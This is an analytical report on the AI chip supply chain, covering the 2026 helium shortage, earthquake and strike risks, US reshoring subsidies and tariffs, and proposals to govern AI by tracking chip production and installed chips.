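The disruption to helium supplies is the best recent test of how chipmakers handle a sudden loss of supply. Factories use helium to cool wafers and detect leaks, and most of these uses have no affordable substitute. Companies extract it from natural gas, and Qatar provided about a third of the world's supply until the war that began in February 2026. Iranian strikes then damaged Qatar's main plant, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz trapped much of the remaining supply.

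East Asia was badly exposed to disruptions in Qatar's helium supply. South Korea bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking*). Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its rare gases from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Large stockpiles are impractical because liquid helium slowly warms up and escapes. A chipmaker can store about six weeks' supply.

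In late March, industry executives said the helium shortage had begun to affect some production, according to Reuters' *Helium Shipment Disruption Begins Impacting Chip Production* (2026). But *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) reported no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or output by mid-May. Both accounts could be right, because industry totals can hide problems at individual factories. In November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) quoted a chemist who had not heard of any plant closing.

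Chipmakers adapted by recycling helium and buying more of it from the United States. TSMC recovers 80–90% of the helium it uses. The United States, the world's largest producer, increased its exports by 70%, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). By July it had become the main source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). The spot price tripled, but helium is a small part of a chip's cost. The American foundry GlobalFoundries expected the shortage to reduce its margin by only about half a percentage point a quarter.

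The adjustment has created a new concentration in the helium supply. Most American helium comes from a single plant in Wyoming, and the US government sold its strategic reserve in 2024. Qatar has said that its damaged plant needs at least three years to recover fully.

Some governments also made the shortage worse by limiting exports to protect their own users. Russia restricted helium exports in April (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*), and China temporarily banned them in July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*). A country can therefore lose supplies even when no one has threatened it.

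A helium shortage is easier to manage than a loss of EUV machines or 3-nanometre wafers. The world lost a third of its helium supply, but other producers could sell chipmakers more and other users could use less. If TSMC's factories stopped, nearly the entire supply of 3-nanometre wafers would be lost, and no American plant could replace it.

### Earthquakes and strikes

Taiwan and Japan have frequent earthquakes, which can crack wafers and knock machines out of alignment. An earthquake near Tainan in January 2025 cost TSMC about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million), or 0.13% of its revenue that year. TSMC protects its buildings and machines against shaking, and engineers usually restart most of the machines within days.

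The Japanese earthquake of March 2011 was more disruptive, stopping plants that made about a quarter of the world's silicon wafers, including Shin-Etsu's largest. Akimitsu cites research on the disaster that found losses spread from damaged firms to their suppliers and customers. He also cites research that found customers lose most when the missing part is specialised and hard to replace, as most inputs to an AI chip are. Chipmakers got through 2011 by drawing on stocks and buying wafers from other suppliers, but they would have fewer options if an earthquake stopped the only maker of a material.

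Strikes have done little harm so far. Samsung's largest union stopped work for more than three weeks in July 2024, and the company reported no loss of production. Chip factories are highly automated, and only a minority of workers took part. But a complete stoppage at Samsung would reduce the world's annual HBM supply by about 3% for each month it lasted (33% ÷ 12), and one at SK Hynix by about 4%, based on revenue shares in the second quarter of 2026. Since memory is already the input in shortest supply, AI chip output would probably fall by a similar percentage.

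### When a toolmaker withdraws its engineers

A company can also use a chokepoint without government involvement. Hanmi did this in April 2025, when it withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix. Until the previous autumn, Hanmi had supplied all the machines that SK Hynix used to bond HBM. Its rival Hanwha then won a large order, allegedly at a higher price, although Hanwha's machines had not yet qualified for the memory that SK Hynix sold to Nvidia.

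Patel and colleagues thought a long stoppage at SK Hynix would have threatened the whole supply of AI chips, because Samsung and Micron could not have replaced the missing memory quickly. SK Hynix had 64% of HBM revenue at the time. If it had stopped shipping for three months and nobody had made up the difference, the world would have lost about 16% of a year's HBM supply (64% × 3 ÷ 12).

The dispute won Hanmi a small order but probably weakened its position. ASMPT, Besi and other companies have been developing competing machines, and SK Hynix now has a stronger reason to buy them. Hanmi also risked its largest customers' trust for a sale that was small compared with the possible damage. That makes a repeat less likely, though a similar dispute could arise over any machine that needs regular service from its only maker.

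### Could an ally withhold supply?

South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan could each seriously damage US chip supply, and all four have export control laws, so they meet both of Farrell and Newman's conditions. But none of them is known to have withheld chips, memory, machines or materials from the United States to win a concession.

| Country | What it could withhold | What it needs from the US | Closest precedent |
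|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 83% of HBM | Chipmaking tools, Nvidia's orders, 28,500 troops | None known |
| Netherlands | All EUV machines | EUV light sources, NATO | Controls on China, at US urging |
| Japan | Most photoresist and mask blanks | Chipmaking tools, a defence treaty | Controls on South Korea, 2019 |
| Taiwan | Nearly all the newest logic dies | Weapons, tools, 75% of TSMC's revenue | Controls on South Africa, 2025 |

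The clearest precedent is Japan's decision in July 2019 to tighten controls on exports of photoresist and two other materials to South Korea, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour. South Korean factories kept running because companies had stocks, found other suppliers and still received some Japanese shipments. South Korea used the time before Japan lifted the controls in 2023 to develop its own suppliers.

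In September 2025, Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office, but suspended the limits within days. South Africa had few ways to retaliate, whereas the United States could cut off Taiwan's supply of weapons and chipmaking tools, and TSMC's access to its main customers.

A complete cut-off of the United States isn't very credible. SK Hynix could sell ordinary DRAM to other buyers during a shortage, but HBM goes almost entirely into AI chips, most of which are designed in America. US law bars sales of HBM to China, the most obvious alternative buyer. ASML is in a similar position with EUV machines, and it couldn't build new ones for anyone without light sources made in San Diego.

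Allies have more credible ways to pressure Washington. They can refuse to adopt new controls on China, as the Dutch government is threatening to do over the MATCH Act, or delay moving production to the United States. In late 2025, Taiwanese officials said that TSMC's overseas factories had to stay two generations behind those at home, which limits how much of its newest production the United States can secure. Since 2023, the European Union has had an "anti-coercion" law that lets it restrict exports to a country that puts economic pressure on a member. Using it against the United States would require the support of most member states, so a quick response is unlikely.

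A shortage could also lead an ally to put its own companies first, as Russia and China did with helium. This seems more likely than a deliberate threat, because a government could present it as protecting its own industry. The United States would also probably respond more mildly than it would to a threat.

### What a year without new chips would do

If chip supplies stopped, AI companies would keep most of their computing power because installed chips work for years, but they would lose growth. Suppose the world's AI chips have a total computing power of 100 units, which has been doubling every year. Factories would normally add 100, 200 and 400 units over the next three years. The table shows what happens if they make nothing in the first year.

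| End of year | No halt | Halt, then planned output | Halt, then output a year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 300 | 200 |
| 3 | 800 | 700 | 400 |

If computing power would otherwise double each year, a one-year halt in supply would leave companies with half of what they would have had. More generally, if it would grow by a factor of g each year, the halt would leave them with 1/g of the planned amount. If factories and toolmakers kept expanding during the halt, as they might during a short blockade, most of the gap would close within two years. If construction also stopped, the total would remain a year behind, at half its planned level. Chip failures would reduce the total further. If 5% of chips broke down during the year, 95 of every 100 units would be left.

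Annual doubling is probably a cautious assumption. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China, or 14% of the total, implies about 20 million worldwide, and Nvidia alone is expected to make 23 million in 2026. If computing power more than doubles each year, a halt would do more damage than this assumption suggests.

The halt would hurt some companies more than others. A developer that already had chips could still serve its existing customers and train new models, but it would have to take chips from one task to expand another. More efficient models would help, since the same chips could do more work each year. A start-up that had been waiting for new capacity would have no existing capacity to use instead.

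A halt would also narrow the American lead over China only slowly. If Chinese designers kept making 1.1 million H100-equivalents a year while everyone else made none, China's total would rise from 2.8 million to 3.9 million after a year. The rest of the world would still have about 17 million, more than four times as much. China's output would probably fall too, because some of it depends on foreign memory.

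How soon a halt affects deliveries depends on where it happens. A halt in shipments of new EUV machines would matter least in the short run, because chipmakers can keep using the machines they have as long as ASML services them. A halt in new logic wafers would normally take about twelve weeks to reduce chip sales, based on Epoch AI's estimate of production times. But partly built chips spend most of that time in Taiwan, so a blockade would trap them and deliveries would fall almost at once.

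## Can the United States make these inputs at home?

The United States can make some of these inputs, but slowly. As of early December 2026, TSMC makes 4-nanometre logic dies in Arizona and Intel makes its own 18A processors there, but no American factory yet produces 3-nanometre dies for TSMC's customers, stacks HBM or does CoWoS packaging. If companies finish everything they have announced, American factories should be doing all three by about 2030. EUV machines and several Japanese materials would still come only from abroad.

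### Grants, tax credits and a stake in Intel

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants for chip factories. Intel won the largest award, $7.9 billion, while TSMC was expected to receive up to $6.6 billion, according to Design & Reuse's *TSMC Announces Updates for TSMC Arizona*. Micron won about $6.2 billion and Samsung $4.7 billion. The Commerce Department pays the grants as companies reach construction and production milestones.

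A tax credit is worth more to most companies. It first covered 25% of the cost of a factory and its equipment, and Congress raised it to 35% in July 2025. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion in Taiwan and 30% more in Arizona:

$20 billion × 1.3 × (1 − 0.35) = $16.9 billion

The credit more than covers a gap of that size, but it doesn't help with running costs, and Taiwan has tax breaks of its own. Under the 2025 law, companies must start construction by the end of 2026 to qualify. That deadline may help explain why TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona factory on 4 December.

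In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of Intel's shares in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants it had not yet paid. It also gave up its right to reclaim earlier grants, so it has less power to insist that Intel build a particular factory. It got an option to buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its foundry business, which makes selling that business less attractive.

### Tariffs and trade deals

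In January 2026 the Trump administration put a 25% tariff on a narrow range of advanced AI chips. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) lists seven exemptions, of which the one for US data centres matters most. Because of that exemption, $143.2 billion worth of processing units entered the country almost untaxed in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). At the full rate, importers would have paid about $36 billion.

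The Computer and Communications Industry Association estimates that ending the exemption would cost the US economy $90 billion a year and lead companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. The association represents several large cloud companies, so it has an interest in keeping the exemption. But a tariff can move production only if buyers have an American supplier to turn to, and they don't yet have one for HBM or CoWoS.

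The Commerce Department's review of the exemption was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has since said that a broad chip tariff is coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to US manufacturing (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). In December, President Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300% on companies without US plants (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*). The US government has also proposed extra duties of up to 25% on South Korean goods, partly because of Korea's large share of the memory market. The duties would not apply to chips, which already fall under a different tariff law (안, 2026, *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*).

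The January 2026 trade deal with Taiwan ties tariff relief to construction. While a Taiwanese company builds a US factory, it can import 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying chip tariffs. Once the factory opens, the allowance falls to 1.5 times. A company building a plant for 10,000 wafers a month could import 25,000 a month tariff-free during construction but only 15,000 afterwards. This gives it a mild reason to build slowly unless the Commerce Department enforces its timetable.

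In 2025, South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States and received an assurance that its chips would get terms no worse than those of a comparable exporter, which in practice means Taiwan. Japan promised $550 billion. Its first three projects were a gas power plant, an oil export terminal and a synthetic diamond factory, so little of that money has gone into chipmaking so far.

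The sums in these announcements overlap. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that runs the CHIPS programme, puts direct investment under the Taiwan deal at $250 billion. Reuters' *TSMC's Arizona Plants Make Cutting-Edge Chips for Apple, Nvidia* (2026) reports that this includes $100 billion TSMC had already committed in 2025. At the December groundbreaking, Trump put TSMC's total at $365 billion, and the company corrected it to $265 billion the same day (Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026)). The lower figure is more than four times what TSMC plans to spend on new capacity worldwide in 2026. If TSMC spent $62 billion to $85 billion a year worldwide and 30% of that went to Arizona, spending the $265 billion would take 10 to 14 years.

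### What is producing, and what is only planned

| Project | Product | Status, early December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm logic | Producing | Since late 2024 |
| Intel Arizona | 18A logic | Producing | Since 2025 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm logic | Installing machines | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Samsung, Texas | 2 nm logic | Preparing for production | Late 2027 |
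| Micron Idaho, first fab | DRAM | Under construction | From 2027 |
| Amkor, Arizona | Advanced packaging | Under construction | 2028 |
| TSMC Arizona, first packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | Possibly 2028 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | HBM stacking | Under construction | Second half of 2029 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2 nm and A16 logic | Under construction | By 2030 |
| Micron, New York | DRAM | Early construction | About 2030 |
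| Intel, Ohio | Logic | Delayed | 2030 or 2031 |
| TSMC Arizona, fifth fab | Newer logic | Ground broken | No date |

("Fab" is the industry's word for a chip factory. The dates for Micron, Amkor and Intel's Ohio plant come from company plans published in 2025.)

TSMC now plans 12 factories and packaging plants in Arizona, one of which is already making chips (City of Phoenix, *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*). TSMC says this first fab's yields match those in Taiwan, and the fab has begun to add to the company's profits (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). These reports suggest that TSMC can transfer a manufacturing process to the United States.

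TSMC's Arizona plant does less for AI than its reputation suggests. Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If a wafer yields about 600 working phone-sized chips, Apple uses some 14,000 wafers a month, or about 70% of the 20,000 TSMC originally planned for the site. The plant has also made Blackwell wafers for Nvidia, but TSMC still did the advanced packaging in Taiwan (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona*).

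TSMC told investors on its October 2026 earnings call that it expects its second Arizona fab to start production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than the 2028 date in the official 2024 timetable recorded by NIST. But TSMC began 3-nanometre production in Taiwan in late 2022, so Arizona will be nearly five years behind. On the same call, TSMC said it would build five or six plants outside Taiwan over the next several years, compared with 13 in Taiwan. It is also looking at sites in Texas and discussing Terafab, a factory planned by Elon Musk, on condition that TSMC runs any plant it takes part in.

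The United States is further behind in making memory than in making logic chips. Micron is American, but it makes the DRAM for its HBM in Japan and Taiwan, so the US share of HBM production is close to zero. Micron plans factories in Idaho and New York and eventually wants to make 40% of its DRAM in the United States. It also intends to package HBM in the country, but only after its Idaho factories are running.

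SK Hynix broke ground on its $4 billion Indiana plant in August 2026, and Lee reports that the company expects volume production in the second half of 2029, a year later than it first announced. The plant will stack and package HBM but won't make the DRAM dies. SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm had planned to spend $45 billion on two flash memory factories in New York, and expected profits from its plant in Dalian, China, to help pay for them. Expanding the Dalian plant required American machines that were subject to US export controls, and the US government would not license them. Solidigm therefore dropped the New York factories, which US industrial policy was trying to attract.

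### Why building in America takes so long

John VerWey of Georgetown University studied chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 and found that construction took an average of 736 days in the United States, compared with 654 in Taiwan and 620 in South Korea. American projects also became slower over the period. TSMC normally needed about two years to build and equip a factory in Asia and expected its first in Arizona to take at least two and a half, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona*. The Arizona factory took about three and a half years.

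Permits were part of the problem. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in January 2025 that the company had to help write about 18,000 rules for the Arizona site, which cost $35 million, because local authorities had never regulated such a factory. A fab's cleanroom also needs filtered air, ultra-pure water, dozens of gases and foundations that barely vibrate.

TSMC finished the second fab's building in 2025 but scheduled its equipment to arrive only in the last quarter of 2026. It hopes to reach volume production less than a year after that. Equipment for the third fab should start arriving in September 2027, so the same pace would mean volume production in the second half of 2028. That may be optimistic, since the third fab will use a newer process and ASML expects to run short of machines.

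Skilled workers are scarce. In 2023 TSMC delayed its first Arizona fab because it couldn't find enough people who knew how to install the equipment, and sent technicians from Taiwan. That year the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US industry's trade group, estimated that companies might fail to fill 67,000 of the 115,000 jobs they would add by 2030. TSMC's first three Arizona fabs should employ 6,000 people, but the enlarged site would need more than 18,000, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026).

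A factory around Hsinchu or Tainan has hundreds of suppliers nearby, while Arizona has few. Wei has said that chemicals cost several times as much in Arizona, and that TSMC found it cheaper to ship sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and truck it to Phoenix. The Arizona fab also has few backups when a supplier fails. In September 2025, a power fault at one supplier briefly stopped the fab and ruined some wafers.

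### How big is the cost gap?

Estimates of the extra cost of making chips in the United States vary because they measure different things. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group, working with the Semiconductor Industry Association, found that building and running a fab for ten years cost about 30% more in the US than in Taiwan or South Korea, and that foreign subsidies explained 40–70% of the difference. TechInsights estimated in 2025 that processing a wafer costs less than 10% more in Arizona than in Taiwan, because machines make up most of the cost and have the same price everywhere. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said her company pays between 5% and 20% more for US-made chips.

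For an AI chip, a premium on logic hardly matters. Logic dies make up about 14% of component costs, so paying 20% more for them adds:

0.14 × 20% = 2.8%

Memory made up 63% of component costs in late 2025, so the same premium on HBM would add almost 13% to those costs. This suggests that time is the main obstacle for logic chips, while American memory factories will find it harder to compete on price once the shortage ends.

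### If every project were finished

Suppose TSMC, Intel, Samsung, Micron, Amkor and SK Hynix complete everything they have announced, on whatever date. The United States could then design a frontier AI chip, fabricate it, add memory and package it without sending anything abroad. The factories would still need supplies from elsewhere:

| Input | US source after completion | What still comes from abroad |
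|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | TSMC, Intel, Samsung | TSMC's newest process |
| HBM | Micron, SK Hynix (stacking) | SK Hynix's DRAM dies; possibly base dies |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Amkor, Intel | Most package substrates |
| Silicon wafers | Several plants, including GlobalWafers in Texas | Part of the volume |
| EUV machines | Light source and some modules | Mirrors, drive laser, final assembly |
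| EUV resist coaters and mask inspection | No equivalent | Nearly all, from Japan |
| EUV mask blanks | No large plant | Nearly all, from Japan |
| Substrate film and glass cloth | No large plant | Nearly all, from Japan |

The inputs in the last four rows would still come almost entirely from abroad, and none of the big announcements covers them. A factory can manage for a while without new EUV machines, but one that runs out of photoresist or substrate film stops within months, and photoresist spoils in storage. Making these cheap materials at home is therefore more urgent than making EUV machines, and also easier. Nittobo's latest glass cloth expansion costs $127 million, about one two-thousandth of the cost of TSMC's Arizona programme.

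Taiwan would also still limit TSMC's overseas factories. A law passed in 2025 bars the company from exporting its most advanced process and requires government approval for its investments abroad (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab*), so even a finished Arizona site would not make the newest chips.

Quantity matters as much as coverage. TSMC said in 2022 that its first two Arizona fabs would make more than 600,000 wafers a year. If half of these come from the 3-nanometre fab, Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt gives:

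300,000 ÷ 55,000 ≈ 5.5 GW a year

This figure assumes that Apple and other customers take none of the output, and it is about a tenth of the 52 GW a year that Altman has talked about. Making the memory to match would take around 930,000 DRAM wafers a year, or 3–4% of world output, which Micron could supply if it reached its goal of making 40% of its DRAM in the United States. In 2025 TSMC expected Arizona to hold about 30% of its 2-nanometre and more advanced capacity once complete. A blockade of Taiwan would then cut American supply severely but not end it, as long as the Arizona fabs could run without help from TSMC's engineers in Taiwan.

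### American light sources

Two US start-ups want to reduce the dependence on ASML. xLight, whose executive chairman is Intel's former chief executive Pat Gelsinger, is developing a free-electron laser as a new source of EUV light. The Commerce Department agreed in December 2025 to invest up to $150 million in return for shares. The laser accelerates electrons to almost the speed of light and sends them between magnets of alternating direction, which make them swerve from side to side and give off light. The wavelength depends on the spacing of the magnets and the energy of the electrons:

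wavelength = magnet period × (1 + K²/2) ÷ (2γ²)

K describes the strength of the magnets, and γ is the electron's total energy divided by its energy at rest. With magnets that repeat every 2 centimetres and a K of 1, producing light of 13.5 nanometres requires a γ of about 1,050, which is an electron energy of about 540 million electronvolts. Reaching that energy takes an accelerator too large to fit inside a lithography machine. xLight plans to put one outside the factory and share its light among as many as 20 ASML machines. A fault in the accelerator could stop all of those machines at once unless the factory had a spare.

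xLight hopes to expose its first wafers in 2028. Even if it succeeds, it will replace a light source that ASML already makes in San Diego. It would remove the need for Trumpf's laser, but the mirrors would still come from Zeiss and the rest of the machine from ASML. The likely benefit is more light, and so more wafers per machine.

Substrate, based in San Francisco, has a more ambitious plan to make X-rays with a particle accelerator and build complete lithography machines for its own foundry. When it announced this in October 2025, it had raised about $100 million and showed printed features 12 nanometres wide. If the method works in a factory, it would remove the need for both ASML and Zeiss. Besides printing fine lines, production machines must align dozens of layers, expose thousands of wafers a day and rarely break down. US national laboratories had a working EUV prototype by 2001, but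 ASML needed many more years to build machines that met these requirements. Substrate has published little about alignment, speed or reliability, and its target of production in 2028 looks very optimistic.

### Sharing supply with allies

The United States can't replace every foreign input, but it could try to make its access to them more reliable. The Trump administration's main attempt is the Pax Silica declaration of December 2025, which Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed with the United States. The Netherlands and Taiwan took part in the first meeting without signing. The members promise to cooperate on minerals, chips, energy and AI infrastructure, but the declaration isn't binding and doesn't oblige anyone to share scarce goods.

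Oil-importing members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports and have agreed procedures for using them together in a crisis. Chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile this way, but allies could keep shared stocks of spare parts and longer-lasting materials, approve substitute materials in advance, and promise not to restrict exports to one another. The helium shortage of 2026 showed why such a promise would be useful. The promise is harder to negotiate while Washington threatens the same allies with tariffs and the MATCH Act.

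Allied governments are also paying for similar factories. Japan is backing TSMC's plants in Kumamoto and Rapidus, a new company that aims to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido from 2027. South Korea supports Samsung and SK Hynix's huge cluster at Yongin. The European Union wants 20% of world chip production by 2030, though its own auditors forecast in 2025 that it would reach 11.7%. Critics argue that these programmes duplicate one another. The programmes compete for the same ASML machines and experienced engineers, and each new foundry makes fewer wafers than TSMC, so it has less production experience to learn from.

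Some duplication protects buyers, because a second plant in another country keeps running through an earthquake or a blockade. A stronger criticism is that governments duplicate the wrong things. At least four subsidised projects aim to make 2-nanometre-class logic chips, while substrate film, glass cloth and EUV mask blanks have received little public money outside Japan.

### Do subsidies risk a glut?

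A new memory fab costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to start, according to CSIS. Companies therefore have to predict demand years ahead, and subsidies encourage them to overestimate it at the same time. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) lists future overcapacity among the risks of the present boom. Many of the plants in the table open between 2027 and 2030, when some forecasters expect the memory shortage to end. In a glut, companies close their most expensive factories first, which may well be the American ones.

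Supporters reply that the policy is meant to create spare capacity for emergencies, like a fire brigade that is idle most of the time. Whether that is worth the money depends on how likely a war over Taiwan is. At an illustrative 1% annual chance, the estimated $2 trillion US loss from such a war averages $20 billion a year. A 35% tax credit on TSMC's entire $265 billion investment would cost at most $93 billion, or about $6 billion a year over 15 years. The credit would therefore pay for itself if the Arizona plants cut American losses by 31%. If the annual chance of war is 0.5%, they would have to cut losses by 62%, which no plant could do while its substrates and resist came from across the Pacific.

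The glut argument is weaker for leading-edge logic than for memory. TSMC builds leading-edge capacity only after checking its customers' demand, whereas memory prices have collapsed repeatedly. Governments could protect American memory plants by offering cloud companies tariff exemptions for signing long-term purchase contracts. SK Hynix's known long-term agreements cover 2027 and 2028, before its Indiana plant opens.

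## Does shared control of the supply make AI easier to govern?

Because so few firms make AI chips and their parts, governments could count new chips and withhold them fairly easily. Tracking the chips already in data centres would be much harder. Some researchers want governments to keep the supply chain concentrated to make AI easier to control, although this also exposes it to blockades, earthquakes and disputes.

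### Why computing power is easier to control than software

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power is the easiest of these to govern because it has four properties:

- **Detectability:** training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a large building that draws a great deal of power.
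- **Excludability:** whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- **Quantifiability:** a regulator can count chips and measure their speed.
- **Concentration:** a few firms dominate several steps of production.

Some steps in chipmaking depend on a single manufacturer, while each of the goods overseen by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59. But inspectors can detect uranium at a border because it is radioactive, and Ansari points out that they can't detect chips this way.

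Sastry and colleagues are mainly concerned with finished chips and the data centres that hold them. The inputs have the same properties to different degrees:

| | HBM | EUV machines | Advanced packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Large plants, but stacks small enough to smuggle | Huge machines that need regular service | A few plants, mostly in Taiwan |
| Excludable | Partly; China stockpiled and smuggled it | Yes; ASML has never delivered one to China | Yes, though more firms now offer it |
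| Quantifiable | By stack and gigabyte | By machine, but output per machine varies | By finished package |
| Makers | Three | One | TSMC, with about 90% |

EUV machines are the easiest to track, but tracking them reveals little about AI because they also print phone and PC chips. Tracking advanced packaging is more informative, since few products other than AI chips need it and an inspector can number each finished package.

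Inspectors can use HBM counts to help check reported GPU output. Each Rubin GPU uses eight stacks, so Nvidia's monthly shipments contain about 576,000. If 2% of packages fail, TSMC uses about 588,000 stacks, of which about 12,000 are scrapped. A packager could then hide up to about 1,500 GPUs a month by reporting good chips as failures, unless inspectors also counted the scrap.

Checks on EUV machines and HBM would both miss Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which needs no EUV machine and probably no HBM. Inspectors would have to visit SMIC, which makes the chip.

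### From a chip registry to a treaty

The mildest proposal is an international registry of AI chips, which Sastry and colleagues describe as one option among several. The factory would give each chip a hard-to-forge identifier. Producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and auditors would look for missing chips. Nobody has yet worked out how to add such an identifier cheaply without damaging the chip.

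Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and they fear that AI far more capable than humans would cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. It would control the hardware in these steps:

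1. Within 120 days, each member country finds every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and places it in a declared data centre.
2. Inspectors monitor the plants that make HBM and logic dies, and then testing, packaging and assembly. The draft's commentary adds key inputs such as EUV machines.
3. They follow each new chip until a declared data centre installs it.
4. Any plant that they can't monitor stops making AI chips.
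5. Members can normally sell AI chips to one another but not to outsiders. Sales of chipmaking equipment need the approval of the treaty's executive council, even between members.
6. The council can cap the world's annual output of AI chips, so that no country can stockpile them and then leave the treaty.

The draft also deals with scrap, at least in data centres. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

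Much of the monitoring needed to govern AI chip production is possible with existing methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 plants that make the newest AI chips. They think that tracking those plants and critical equipment such as EUV machines could prevent secret production for years. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate the technical readiness of each measure. They judge that governments could already use satellite images and electricity data to detect new chip factories and confirm that an existing one had shut down. Inspecting working factories and controlling their equipment would take significant effort. The least developed measure is checking that new chips contain hardware to enforce the rules, because no working prototype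 of that hardware exists yet.

Barnett and colleagues also propose a simpler plan, a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips. Rival countries would only have to check that nobody was making them. But TSMC's 3-nanometre lines make phone processors as well as Rubin dies. Satellites could confirm that a whole factory had closed, but closing it would also stop production of the phone processors. Inspectors would have to go inside to confirm that only the AI chips had stopped. Halting CoWoS packaging would do less harm to other products, but it would miss chips designed not to need it.

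### Which governments would have a veto?

The draft treaty gives formal power to only two governments. The executive council would begin with the United States and China, and either could block any decision. Inspectors would also need access in several other places:

| Government | What inspectors would monitor there | Formal veto |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Most of the largest AI data centres, Intel, TSMC Arizona | Yes |
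| China | Data centres, SMIC, CXMT | Yes |
| Taiwan | TSMC's logic and packaging plants | No |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung | No |
| Netherlands | ASML's sales of machines | No |
| Japan | Micron's DRAM plant, chipmaking equipment | No |

The council could later admit countries with particular influence over AI development, which might include some of these countries. For Taiwan, Scher and colleagues suggest copying a nuclear arrangement. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. A similar agreement on chips would let inspectors into TSMC without settling Taiwan's status. It would also let the United States and China limit the output of Taiwan's most important company without giving Taiwan a vote.

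Under the equipment rule, China could stop ASML from selling a machine to TSMC's plant in Arizona, and the United States could stop SMIC from buying one. The Dutch government already objects when the United States alone tries to decide what ASML may sell, so it would probably resist giving China a say as well.

The governments without a vote would still have leverage, because inspectors can't enter a South Korean factory unless Seoul lets them in. The draft would counter this by denying AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out. Such a threat against South Korea would normally not be credible, since the United States needs Korean memory to make more AI chips. But a government that had agreed to restrain AI would lose less by going without that memory, so the threat would be more believable.

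Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls on chipmaking equipment make an agreement easier by reducing the number of countries that have to join. The controls do this by hindering countries that might otherwise build their own chip industries. But China has to join in any case, and because the current controls are aimed mainly at China, they may also make it less willing to agree.

### Chips that are already installed

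Monitoring factories does nothing about chips that have already left them. If inspectors had found 99% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the spring of 2026, 200,000 would still have been missing. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed for 90 days, these could perform:

200,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about 600 times the draft treaty's limit. The missing chips would probably belong to many owners who couldn't easily combine them, but a government hiding chips could keep them together. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but expect the search to become quite difficult below about 100.

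In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) urges governments to start tracking existing chips now. He also suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. He considers new production considerably easier to track, but warns that smuggling and legal sales to more countries are making existing chips harder to find.

### Cheaper training

Better algorithms make untracked chips more dangerous over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s as the largest cluster to leave unmonitored, partly because a cluster of that size would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The table shows how long the same cluster would take to match the result of those operations as algorithms improve.

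| Years of further progress | 3 times less computation a year | 60 times less a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 12 days |
| 2 | 12 weeks | 5 hours |
| 3 | 4 weeks | 5 minutes |

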